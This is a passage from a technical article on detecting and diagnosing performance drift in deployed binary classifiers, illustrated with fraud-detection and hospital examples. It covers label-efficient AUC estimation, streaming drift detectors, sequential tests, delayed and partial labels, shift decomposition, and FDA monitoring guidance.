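Labelled samples also differ from the population by chance, and the unlabelled cases can help correct for that. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) shows how to do this for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the AUC. Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predicted labels only to adjust an estimate made from real labels.

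Let $f(x)$ be the predicted chance that a case is positive. Write $\mathrm{AUC}^f$ for the AUC computed with these predictions in place of labels, as CBPE does with calibrated scores. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}=\mathrm{AUC}_{lab}+\omega\left(\mathrm{AUC}^f_{all}-\mathrm{AUC}^f_{lab}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_{lab}$ uses the real labels, "lab" means the labelled cases and "all" means every case. The weight $\omega$ comes from the data and makes the variance as small as possible.

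Suppose 500 labelled accounts give an AUC of 0.760. The predicted labels give 0.857 on those accounts and 0.849 on all 50,000, which suggests that the labelled accounts were slightly easier than average. With $\omega=1$ the corrected estimate is $0.760+(0.849-0.857)=0.752$. The true AUC is 0.747, so the predicted labels overestimate it by about 0.10, but this error appears in both predicted AUCs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In large samples the method gives the right answer for any $f$, and its variance is never higher than that of the labels alone.

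How much it saves depends on $f$. If $n$ cases have labels and $N$ do not, the formula in the paper amounts to

$$V=V_{lab}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a case's effect on the AUC computed with real labels and its effect on the AUC computed with predicted ones. With many unlabelled cases and $\rho=0.5$, the variance falls by a quarter.

Zou and colleagues simulated 1,000 labelled cases with between 1,250 and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and repeated each setting 2,500 times. Using the true probabilities as predictions reduced the standard errors most. A random forest trained on all the inputs did almost as well, and one that lacked two useful inputs did worse. Random noise did not reduce the standard error of the AUC, but it still reduced those of the true and false positive rates. This is because the method uses the share of all cases above the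 threshold even when the predictions are useless, and a labelled sample with too many cases above the threshold tends to overstate both rates. Confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

The paper's one real example measures how well a wine's density separates red from white, with labels for somewhat more than a fifth of 4,497 wines. Adding predictions reduced the standard error of the AUC from 0.0153 to 0.0082, as much as having 3.5 times as many labels would. Labelling every wine would have reduced it to 0.0069. This is a favourable case because the predictions came from another model that used all the chemical measurements and had an AUC of 0.996, so they could nearly replace the labels.

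A team can use the tested classifier's own scores as $f$. Zou and colleagues show that this normally still reduces the variance, but the reduction may be small. For the fraud classifier before the new scheme, perfectly calibrated scores would reduce the variance of the AUC by only about 8%, so 500 labels would give the same precision as about 540 without $f$. A concept shift usually makes the scores worse predictors, which makes the reduction even smaller, though the estimate stays valid.

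The basic method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. An extended version uses inverse-probability weights to allow labelling to depend on the inputs. It requires that cases with the same inputs are equally likely to be labelled whatever their class, and that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. (The printed formula for the weighted true positive rate counts positives below the threshold, so it gives the share of positives that the classifier misses.) Neither version makes it safe to combine last year's labels with this year's unlabelled cases, because that would again assume that the posterior has not changed, an assumption that fails in example C.

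### Recomputing the AUC over a moving window

A team that receives labels continuously can recompute the AUC over a sliding window of recent cases, dropping the oldest case when a new label arrives. Brzezinski and Stefanowski call such a measure prequential AUC and studied its properties in a 2017 paper. "Prequential" means that the classifier scores each case before the case's label is used for training. According to *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019), which adopted the measure, Brzezinski and Stefanowski found in experiments that it was consistent with the AUC on unchanging data and worked well on streams with imbalanced classes and drift. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) notes that the software has to keep the recent cases in memory, because each new score must be compared with the stored scores of the other class.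 *Efficient estimation of AUC in a sliding window* (2019) is about reducing the computation needed for that update.

A window of 500 accounts has a standard error of 0.034, the same as the single audit. After the new scheme appears, the window still contains old accounts until 500 new ones have arrived. Halfway through, its AUC is about 0.80, a change small enough to be noise. A shorter window reacts sooner but is noisier, and it may contain no positives at all.

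If positives arrive independently with a base rate of $\pi$, a window of $W$ cases contains none with probability $(1-\pi)^W$. At a base rate of 1%, 37% of windows of 100 cases contain no positives, and a window needs 459 cases to bring that figure below 1%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that rare events often arrive in bursts, which makes windows without any much more common. In their simulation, two kinds of event each made up about 8% of cases. If the events had arrived independently, a window of 60 cases would have lacked a given kind less than 1% of the time, but with bursts it did so 58% of the time. When a window has no positives, some software records the true positive rate as zero, so the dashboard shows a sharp drop that never happened. A team can avoid this by using the last 250 positives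 and the last 250 negatives, though the positives may then be rather old.

### Why the error rate is the wrong thing to watch

Two widely used drift detectors track the classifier's error rate instead. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, keeps a running error rate and its standard deviation, and records both when their sum is lowest. It raises an alarm when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate by three times the recorded standard deviation. ADWIN, from 2007, keeps a window of recent errors and compares its older and newer parts at many possible split points. It drops the older part when the two averages differ too much.

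The error rate is one minus the accuracy, so it depends on the base rate. The fraud team's error rate is 13.1% at its usual threshold. If fraud doubles to 20% of accounts and nothing else changes, the error rate rises to 16.3%, although the ROC curve has not moved. The new scheme in example A does lower the curve, but it raises the error rate only to 14.8%. A detector based on the error rate would therefore react more strongly to the harmless change in base rate than to the new scheme. The error rate is unaffected by the base rate only when the classifier makes errors equally often in both classes.

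The remedy is to follow each class separately. Streaming papers call the true positive rate recall, and both recall and specificity are averages within one class, so a label shift leaves them alone. Prati and de Faria update each as a running average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{recall}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{recall}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{score above the threshold}],$$

with a fading factor $\alpha$ such as 0.98, and they apply this step only when a positive arrives. Specificity has its own average, which changes only when a negative arrives. If the average faded with every case instead, it would give too much weight to periods when positives were common. In one of their worked examples, such an average gives a recall of 0.625 when the current recall is 0.5. The alarm statistic adds up the squared changes in recall and specificity since a reference period, each divided by its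 variance.

On simulated streams of 1,000 to 3,000 cases, a label shift did not raise this monitor's false alarm rate, but it raised DDM's by as much as 70 percentage points when the classifier had a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The class-by-class monitor detected a sudden drop of 0.2 in specificity 86% of the time, and the same drop in recall 53% of the time. Drops in recall are harder to detect because positives are usually scarcer. In streams of 1,000 cases, the monitor detected the drop in recall 19% of the time when about 25 positives arrived after the change, and 85% of the time when about 250 did.

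Prati and de Faria also used real data on electricity prices, flight delays and network attacks, with classifiers that they trained once and never updated. They drew cases at random from each class to control the base rate, and damaged some inputs partway through. The monitor detected the damage in 90% to 98% of runs. But when they kept the electricity and flight data in their original order, the monitor raised alarms in at least 68% of the runs with no damage. This happened partly because neighbouring cases resemble each other, which makes the averages noisier than the formula assumes. Prati and de Faria attribute the rest to real changes within the classes. They count these alarms as false because they had not caused the changes, but a team checking an old ROC curve would want to know about those changes.

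Monitoring recall and specificity at one threshold also has limitations. In example D, every score rises, so both rates change and the monitor raises an alarm, although only the threshold needs adjusting. A change elsewhere on the curve may leave both rates unchanged. Tracking the windowed AUC as well helps in both cases.

### Looking at the data many times

A test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team runs it once. With a separate sample each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}=93\%$. Each value of a moving average resembles the last, so there are fewer independent chances for error, but repeated testing still raises the false alarm rate. When Prati and de Faria used the ordinary threshold at every step, they got false alarms in between 8% and 68% of runs without any change.

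They solved this by simulating streams without a change and choosing the threshold that only 5% of them ever crossed. In one setting, the threshold was 12.0 for a stream of 1,000 cases and 20.8 for one of 3,000, so the team has to decide in advance how long it will monitor. The Bonferroni correction also works for a fixed number of looks. But with 52 weekly audits of 500 accounts, the AUC would have to fall by 0.113 instead of 0.067 to trigger an alarm, and any single week's audit would usually miss the fall in example A.

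With a sequential test, a team can check the results after every label and stop at any time. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. The fraud team can build one from the true positive rate, starting with a value of 1 and updating it whenever a random audit turns up a fraud. If the classifier caught the fraud, the team multiplies the value by the feared true positive rate divided by the old one, $0.417/0.586=0.71$. If the classifier missed it, the team multiplies by the feared miss rate divided by the old one, $0.583/0.414=1.41$.

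If nothing has changed, the expected factor is $0.586\times0.71+0.414\times1.41=1$, so the value has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore raise an alarm at 20, which happens here when misses outnumber catches by nine. If the new scheme has arrived, the alarm takes about 54 frauds on average, or 540 randomly chosen accounts, which is close to the size of the single audit.

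The guarantee assumes that the team knows the old rate exactly. A team with a small reference set can use a lower figure, such as 0.50 instead of 0.586, but will then be slower to raise an alarm. Late changes also take longer to detect, because the value shrinks towards zero during a long healthy period and then has to grow back. Resetting the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1 avoids this delay, but false alarms will then eventually occur, and the team has to choose a threshold that makes them acceptably rare.

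### Labels for only some of the cases

All of this assumes that the team can choose which cases to label, but in practice labels often come from ordinary work that depends on the classifier. A fraud team, for example, mostly investigates accounts that the classifier flags. If it investigates only those and counts the rest as honest, the measured true positive rate will be 100%, because every fraud it finds is one the classifier caught. In example A, the only sign of trouble would then be a fall in precision from 39% to 32%, which a drop in the base rate could also cause.

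A small random audit of the unflagged accounts fixes this. Of 10,000 accounts after the change, the team investigates the 1,317 flagged ones as usual and finds 417 frauds. It also investigates a random 2% of the rest, or 174 accounts, and finds about 12 frauds (11.66 before rounding). Each represents 50 frauds among the unflagged accounts, so the classifier missed an estimated 583, and the true positive rate is $417/(417+583)=0.417$. The standard error is about 0.07, the same as from labelling 500 accounts at random, but the audit takes about a third of the extra work.

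In lending, the flagged cases are the ones missing labels, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Prati and de Faria simulated this with a classifier that flags risky cases. Every unflagged case got a label, but only a random 10% of flagged cases were audited and labelled. Since most of the positives the classifier caught had no label, the recall measured on labelled cases was too low by 0.43. Weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of getting a label reduced the average error to 0.03, though individual estimates still varied by about 0.14.

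The weights work only if the audit is random. In one variant, flagged positives had a 30% chance of being audited and flagged negatives 5%, as might happen if experienced staff picked the cases that looked suspicious. Weights based only on the flag then overstated recall by 0.23.

### Labels that arrive late

A bank may confirm a fraud only weeks after the payment, when the customer disputes it. If the delay doesn't depend on the case, the labelled cases are a fair sample of a slightly earlier period, and the estimate is merely out of date. It is safest to group cases by the date the classifier scored them and wait until nearly all the labels for that date have arrived.

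A delay that differs between positives and negatives does little harm to measured recall, because recall uses only the positives. Prati and de Faria describe a run in which positives took 60 steps to confirm and negatives took 5, and the measured recall was 0.859 against a true recall of 0.711. They attribute the gap to over-representation of the class confirmed first, but extra negatives can't change an average over positives. The gap was probably chance, since the average error was only 0.003 across 200 runs of another simulation with a similar delay. A delay that differs among the positives is a more serious risk. If investigators confirm obvious frauds in days and subtle ones in months, recall measured on recent cases will always look too high.

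To avoid waiting for labels, Prati and de Faria give each unlabelled case a stand-in, the classifier's score calibrated on the labels that have arrived so far. As in CBPE, the stand-in counts as a fraction of a positive. When the label arrives, it replaces the stand-in. Cases that never get a label keep their stand-in. The table shows the average error in recall. In every row except the first, most flagged cases never get a label, as in the lending example.

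| Data | Delay | Labelled cases only | With stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, every label arrives | Longer for positives | −0.003 | +0.055 |
| Simulation | None | −0.434 | +0.013 |
| Simulation | Longer for positives | −0.438 | +0.094 |
| Card fraud | None | −0.426 | −0.010 |
| Card fraud | Same for both classes | −0.416 | −0.140 |
| Card fraud | Longer for positives | −0.422 | −0.137 |
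| Network attacks | Longer for positives | −0.266 | −0.004 |

The stand-ins remove most of the error from missing labels when there is no delay. When positive labels take longer to arrive in the simulation, the labels that have arrived contain too few of the recent positives, the calibration is off, and about a fifth of the error remains. In the first row, the stand-ins make a good estimate worse. Delay also increases the error on the card fraud data, but by about the same amount whether or not it depends on the label, so something other than slower positive labels must be the cause there. On the network data, recall is nearly right but the stand-ins understate specificity by about 0.075. Inverse-probability weights kept the error in recall within 0.005 on both real datasets, with or without delay, but they used exact audit probabilities, which a team has only if it designed the audit.

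Calibration is essential to the method. When Prati and de Faria used the raw, uncalibrated scores on the card data, they estimated an F1-score of 0.947, but the true one was 0.012. Every flagged case has a high score, so using the raw scores amounts to assuming that the classifier's flags are mostly correct.

Concept shift causes a more serious problem, because the stand-ins reflect how scores related to labels in the past. After a change like the one in example A, they count much of the new fraud as honest until the real labels arrive, just as the label-free estimators do. If labels take longer to arrive than the window lasts, the estimate consists entirely of stand-ins. The simulation still gave good results in that situation, but it kept the relation between scores and labels fixed.

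### Labels that the classifier has altered

Even complete and prompt labels can mislead when people act on the scores. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital would develop an infection without treatment, and a classifier flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the other 900. Its AUC, computed from the flags alone, is 0.85. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 infections. Those 40 patients stay well, so they count as false alarms in the records.

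| Infections prevented among flagged patients | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| Half | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.764 |
| All | 0 | 0.173 | 0.413 |

The classifier still ranks patients as well as before. But if the treatment works perfectly, the only patients who fall ill are those the classifier missed, so its measured AUC is worse than chance. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure, because those labels record outcomes for patients whose doctors had seen the scores, while the old AUC measured how well the classifier predicts outcomes for patients whose doctors had not.

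The error can also make the classifier look better than it is. If doctors order more tests for flagged patients, they will find mild infections that they would have missed in other patients.

The cleanest solution is to measure the AUC where nobody acts on the scores, as the Mass General Brigham hospitals did when they ran the sepsis model without showing its scores to clinicians. Once a classifier is in use, the team has to hide the scores for a random share of cases. A company can probably do this with a few low-value payments, but a hospital may find it hard to justify for a dangerous disease with an effective treatment. Sometimes the team can instead use a label recorded before anyone intervenes, such as a blood test taken at the time of the alarm. It must then remeasure the reference data with the same label. Otherwise, it has to estimate what would have happened without treatment, and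 the audit then depends on assumptions.

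## Working out what changed and what to do with the old estimate

When an audit or a monitor suggests that the AUC has fallen, how much of the old curve the team can still use depends on what changed. The team should first rule out a difference in how the two sets of cases were defined, counted or recorded. It can then test for changes in the base rate, the two classes and the posterior, in that order, because a change in the base rate can look like a change in the posterior.

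### Testing the base rate, the classes and the posterior

Estimating the base rate takes the fewest labels. In a random audit of 500 accounts, the fraud team in example A would find about 50 frauds, which gives a 95% interval of 7.4% to 12.6%. This interval excludes the 6.5% that black-box shift estimation would give, but it doesn't prove that the base rate is unchanged. If the old rate also came from 500 accounts, the two rates would have to differ by about 3.7 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

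Next, the team tests the scores of the new positives against those of the old positives, then does the same for the negatives. The ROC curve depends only on the score distributions of these two classes. In example A, the largest gap between the old and new distributions of fraud scores is 0.18, ten times the gap for all accounts together. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's threshold falls to 0.18 with about 113 frauds in each set, or about 1,130 accounts labelled at random. Without labels, the test has to detect the smaller gap, which takes 11,300 accounts per window.

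Comparing mean scores is more sensitive here. With about 80 frauds in each set, it has an 80% chance of detecting the change, though it would miss a change in spread alone. The honest accounts' scores have not changed, so the team should examine the frauds, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, where the new scheme is most common.

To test the posterior, the team groups the labelled cases by score and compares the share of positives in each group with the old share. It has to allow for the base rate first. If the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and the classes stay the same, the odds of being positive change by the same factor at every score:

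$$\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}}=\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In example C, the odds fall to 0.47 times their old value at the high score and rise to 2.6 times their old value at the low score, and no change in the base rate could cause both.

A constant factor is harder to interpret. In example D, where every score rises by 0.5, the odds fall to 0.47 times their old value at every score. They would fall by the same factor if the scores did not change and the base rate fell from 10% to 5%. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to count the labelled positives, which is a good reason to count them first.

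The risk at a given score can also change when the risk at given inputs has not, as it did for the classifier that did not use age. The team should repeat the comparison within groups that the classifier may not distinguish before concluding that the posterior has changed.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends a shorter sequence. A hospital first tests for label shift and, if it finds none, runs a two-sample test on the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The paper recommends testing the joint distribution because ordinary two-sample tests cannot directly test a conditional distribution such as $P(y\mid x)$. It defines concept drift as a change in the posterior and assumes that the inputs have not changed, so a hospital can attribute a positive result to the posterior only if it has also checked the inputs. But if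 the base rate is constant, the joint distribution changes exactly when the distribution of inputs within at least one class changes, so the joint test also detects concept shift as defined here.

When the base rate and the classes may both have changed, the paper suggests testing each class separately, if there are enough labels in each. At a base rate of 1%, finding 113 frauds means labelling about 11,300 random accounts. The joint test doesn't avoid this problem, because most of its sample is honest accounts that have not changed.

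### Measuring every shift on one scale

Separate tests give p-values, which do not show which change is larger. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, propose a method called DetectShift that measures all the changes in the same units. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over new cases of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it splits in two ways:

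$$\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}=\mathrm{KL}_{y}+\mathrm{KL}_{x\mid y}=\mathrm{KL}_{x}+\mathrm{KL}_{y\mid x}.$$

So the total change equals the change in the base rate plus the change within the classes, and it also equals the change in the inputs plus the change in the posterior. The table shows this identity for three cases: the classifier from example C if the base rate doubles from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, example C itself, and the clinic whose shares of clear and unclear patients swapped.

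| Case | Total | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate doubles | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Example C | 0.027 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Clinic with swapped shares | 0.832 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0 |

Doubling the base rate changes the posterior about as much as example C does, but only example C changes the ROC curve. The $P(x\mid y)$ column is therefore the one to check for changes that could affect the curve. It also includes changes in inputs that the classifier ignores, unless the team runs the method on the classifier's scores instead.

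The team estimates the joint divergence with a domain classifier trained on inputs and labels, the input divergence with one trained on inputs alone, and the label divergence from label counts. Subtracting the label divergence from the joint divergence gives the term for $P(x\mid y)$, and subtracting the input divergence instead gives the term for $P(y\mid x)$. To test $P(x\mid y)$, the team runs a permutation test that shuffles the "old" and "new" tags only among cases of the same class. To test $P(y\mid x)$, it fits a model of the posterior, draws artificial labels for the new cases from that model, and recomputes the divergence.

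The test of the posterior has the weakest control over false alarms. Its false alarm rate can exceed the nominal 5% by up to the distance between the fitted and true posteriors, measured jointly over all the new test labels, so small errors on each case can add up. The other tests keep their false alarm rate even when the classifiers are poor, although they then detect fewer shifts.

Maia Polo and colleagues tried the method on Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, using 20,000 people a month and five inputs. The task was to predict whether someone would fall 30 days behind on a debt within three months. The inputs and the classes drifted steadily away from the first month. From February 2020, when the three-month outcomes began to include the pandemic, the base rate and the posterior accounted for more of the total shift. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that this was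 because banks gave customers longer to pay.

In another experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues gradually replaced handwritten digits from one collection with digits from another. Their tests detected changes in $P(x)$ and $P(x\mid y)$ but not in $P(y)$ or $P(y\mid x)$, so they concluded that reweighting the old data should be enough. A classifier retrained on the reweighted data did predict the new digits better.

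### Splitting the loss between inputs and posterior

A large shift can do little harm and a small one a lot, so the team may prefer to split the loss itself. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing old and new cases on inputs that are common in both periods. Write $R_{old}(x)$ and $R_{new}(x)$ for the classifier's error rate at inputs $x$ in each period, and $S$ for a shared distribution with density proportional to

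$$\frac{p_{old}(x)\,p_{new}(x)}{p_{old}(x)+p_{new}(x)}.$$

The rise in the overall error rate is then the sum of three parts:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_{old}]-\mathbb{E}_{old}[R_{old}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_{new}-R_{old}]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{new}[R_{new}]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_{new}]\big).$$

The middle part holds the inputs fixed and changes the posterior. The first part is large when difficult but familiar cases have become more common. The last part is large when the classifier does badly on cases that were previously rare or absent. A domain classifier provides the weights that make each labelled sample match $S$.

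Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with problems they created themselves. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input, then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In the other two experiments, the training data either contained only people aged 25 or under or overrepresented them, and the model then had to predict employment in the general population.

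| Problem | Familiar, harder cases | Changed posterior | Unfamiliar cases | Remedy | Accuracy after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education missing | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

The losses are in percentage points. In the Maryland experiment the standard errors are 0.66, 0.97 and 0.68, so only the posterior's share is clearly above zero. The posterior differed between the states because a cause of employment was missing, and adding it removed most of the problem. This is encouraging because the team didn't need a large new sample.

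The two input parts are a rougher guide. When young people were only over-represented, most of the loss was still assigned to unfamiliar cases, yet reweighting the existing data worked well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two can be somewhat arbitrary.

The split also depends on how the team describes the inputs. For a satellite image classifier, Cai and colleagues used the network's internal features as the inputs. With ordinary training, the posterior accounted for none of the loss of about 7 points. They then tried a training method designed to make the features of old and new images similar. The total loss was about the same, but 5.3 points of it now came from the posterior.

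The method works for averages over single cases, such as the error rate. The AUC averages over pairs, so the theory and its confidence intervals do not apply to it. A team can still compute the weighted AUC at each step. For the clinic with swapped shares, the AUC is 0.892 on the old patients, 0.850 on the shared distribution with either the old or the new posterior, and 0.772 on the new patients. The whole loss of 0.120 therefore comes from the change in inputs. In example C the inputs have not changed, so the whole loss of 0.167 comes from the change in the posterior.

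### What to do with the old curve

| Finding | Old estimate | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate changed | Keep the curve and the AUC | Reconsider the threshold | Each class has the same scores as before |
| Both classes' scores moved together | Keep the AUC | Reset the threshold | The order of the scores is the same |
| The mix of inputs changed and the posterior did not | Replace it | Reweight the reference data and recompute | The old labels still give the right risk for each kind of case |
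| The posterior changed by more than the base rate explains | Withdraw it | Label new cases, then retrain the classifier or restrict its use | The old labels record a relation that no longer holds |
| Cause unknown | Report it as historical, with its date and population | Use the latest labelled audit and keep looking | Nothing connects the old cases to the new ones |

The two findings that let the team keep the AUC apply only if a labelled audit did not confirm a fall in it. Both commonly explain alarms raised on unlabelled data.

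**If only the base rate changed**, the team recalculates the slope that weighs missed positives against false alarms, and may choose a different point on the same curve. Precision needs updating even if the threshold stays the same. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes code for updating it under three different assumptions. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and the base rate rises from 10% to 20%. If precision is assumed to carry over, it stays at 47%. If the true and false positive rates carry over, precision rises to 67%. The third assumption is that the odds of several quantities, including precision and the share of cases flagged, are all multiplied by the same factor, chosen to produce the new base rate. This gives a precision of 61%. A team whose tests found no change within either class has grounds for choosing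 67%.

If doctors or investigators see the score as a probability, it needs the same correction. At these base rates the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so a score of 0.50 should become 0.69.

**Both classes' scores moved together.** In example D, raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the old operating point. The team should use the labelled audit to confirm that the AUC is still about the same, because it can change even when both means move by the same amount.

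**The mix of inputs changed.** Importance weighting, described earlier, is the simplest way to recompute the curve. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) sets out when a team can assess a model in a population for which it has inputs but no labels. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives three estimators of the AUC for such a population. One weights the reference cases, another predicts the missing labels from the inputs, and a "doubly robust" one combines the two. In large samples, the combined estimator is right if either the weights or the predictions are right.

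If the team has some new labels, it should compare the reweighted AUC with the AUC measured on those labels. A clear difference means the posterior changed after all, or that the reference data lack some of the new kinds of case. In Example B, the reference data lack some of these cases, so the clinic has to rely on new labels even though the posterior has not changed.

**The posterior changed** in examples A and C. More old data will not help in this case, and mixing old labels with new ones would hide part of the loss in performance. Retraining on new labels produces a different classifier with its own ROC curve, so the team must hold back some of those labels to measure it. Updating the classifier continuously makes this harder. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* points out that auditors then have to evaluate a classifier that keeps changing, and that the updates can make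 it worse without anyone noticing.

While retraining the classifier, the team can sometimes restrict the old one to groups where its ROC curve still holds. If the audit shows that the curve holds for business accounts, for example, the team can keep using the scores for those accounts and review personal accounts by hand. The team should choose the group before looking at the audit results, or test the curve for that group on fresh labels.

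**Nobody knows the cause.** The old figure still correctly describes the old cases. The fraud team could write, "The AUC was 0.856 on accounts opened before the new scheme appeared. We do not know how well this applies to current accounts." Adding the dates and the number of frauds would let readers judge how relevant the figure is.

### A small model that checks the old one

A team with too few labels to retrain a large classifier may still have enough to learn where it makes mistakes. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a small audit model to do this. Its main example of a shifting problem is fraud.

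The team splits its new labelled cases in half. On one half, it trains the audit model to predict whether the old classifier got each case right. The audit model can use the original inputs, the old classifier's confidence, and a measure of how unusual the case is. If the audit model gives a case a 60% chance of being classified correctly and the old classifier answered "honest", the combined system treats the account as 60% likely to be honest.

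The software uses the other half to set the error rate. For each of those cases, it measures how atypical the true label is, given the combined probabilities. With 250 cases and a target of 90%, it takes the 226th smallest of these values as a cutoff. For every later account, it returns each label whose value is no higher than the cutoff. It may return "fraud", "honest" or both, and an investigator can review the accounts that get both.

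This guarantees that the true label is in the answer at least 90% of the time, whatever the earlier shift was, provided that later cases come from the same population as the new labelled ones. The guarantee is also an average over all accounts. When 90% of accounts are honest, a system that always answers "honest" meets the guarantee without finding any fraud, so the fraud team would need a higher target or a separate guarantee for frauds.

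Another version of the method gives the guarantee separately for cases that the audit model considers more or less reliable, for example with cutoffs at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. How well this protects the cases that really are unreliable depends on how often the audit model misgroups cases. Zhou and colleagues report that their experiments support both versions, but that protecting difficult cases better means giving more answers with several labels.

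The audit model still needs examples of failure. In example A, 250 new labelled accounts would include about 15 missed frauds, roughly 8 of them from the new scheme. That is very little to learn from unless the scheme has an obvious sign, such as the new payment app. The combined probabilities are also a new score, so the old ROC curve doesn't apply to them.

### Settling the rules before an alarm

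A team can agree more easily on what counts as a serious loss of performance before it has seen one. A monitoring plan should specify the smallest loss that matters, the number of labels the team will pay for, the rule for raising an alarm, and the person who must act on it.

The smallest loss and the label budget depend on each other. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* proposes a test that raises an alarm only when the data show that the loss is larger than a tolerance set in advance. Suppose the fraud team sets the tolerance at 0.05 and measures the old and the new AUC on 2,000 random accounts each. The measured loss then has to exceed about 0.09 to trigger an alarm, and the fall in example A would trigger one about three times in four. With 500 accounts in each sample, the measured loss has to exceed about 0.13, and the same fall would trigger an alarm only about a third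 of the time. Labeling fewer accounts therefore makes the rule more lenient, even though the tolerance is the same.

The paper describes this test as useful for showing that performance has lasted, but failing to find a loss is weak evidence that there is none. A hospital that needs stronger evidence can instead require the data to show that the loss is below 0.05 before it keeps the classifier. With 2,000 accounts in each sample, the measured loss would have to be under about 0.01 to pass. Even an unchanged classifier would fail about a third of the time, so this stricter rule is practical only with a larger audit.

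The paper's other option is to set a fixed minimum, such as an AUC of 0.80, regardless of the old AUC. This suits a team with a small reference dataset, because the error in the old AUC no longer matters. However, a very good classifier's AUC can fall a long way before anyone responds.

The alarm rule should also specify how often the team checks for a change and which tests it runs afterwards. With the Bonferroni correction, the four tests of the base rate, the positives, the negatives and the calibration would each have a false alarm rate of 1.25%, so they would need more labels.

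Finally, the plan should name someone with the authority to change the threshold, hide the scores or withdraw the published AUC, and set a deadline for doing so. In a hospital, this should probably not be the person who bought the software.

### What regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked for views on such plans but has not yet settled what they must contain. On 30 September 2025 it issued a *Request for Public Comment* on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices and how to identify and manage "performance drift", including by detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs. The topics include monitoring triggers and response protocols, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA states that the request is not meant to communicate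 proposed or final regulatory expectations.

A discussion paper on devices that use generative AI followed in August 2026. It describes several ways to match monitoring after release to a device's risk, and FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026 (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. The discussion paper covers only devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or function, which leaves out most classifiers of the kind discussed here.

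More guidance may come soon, as *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. For now, a hospital or manufacturer has to choose its own smallest loss and be ready to defend it. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after deployment.
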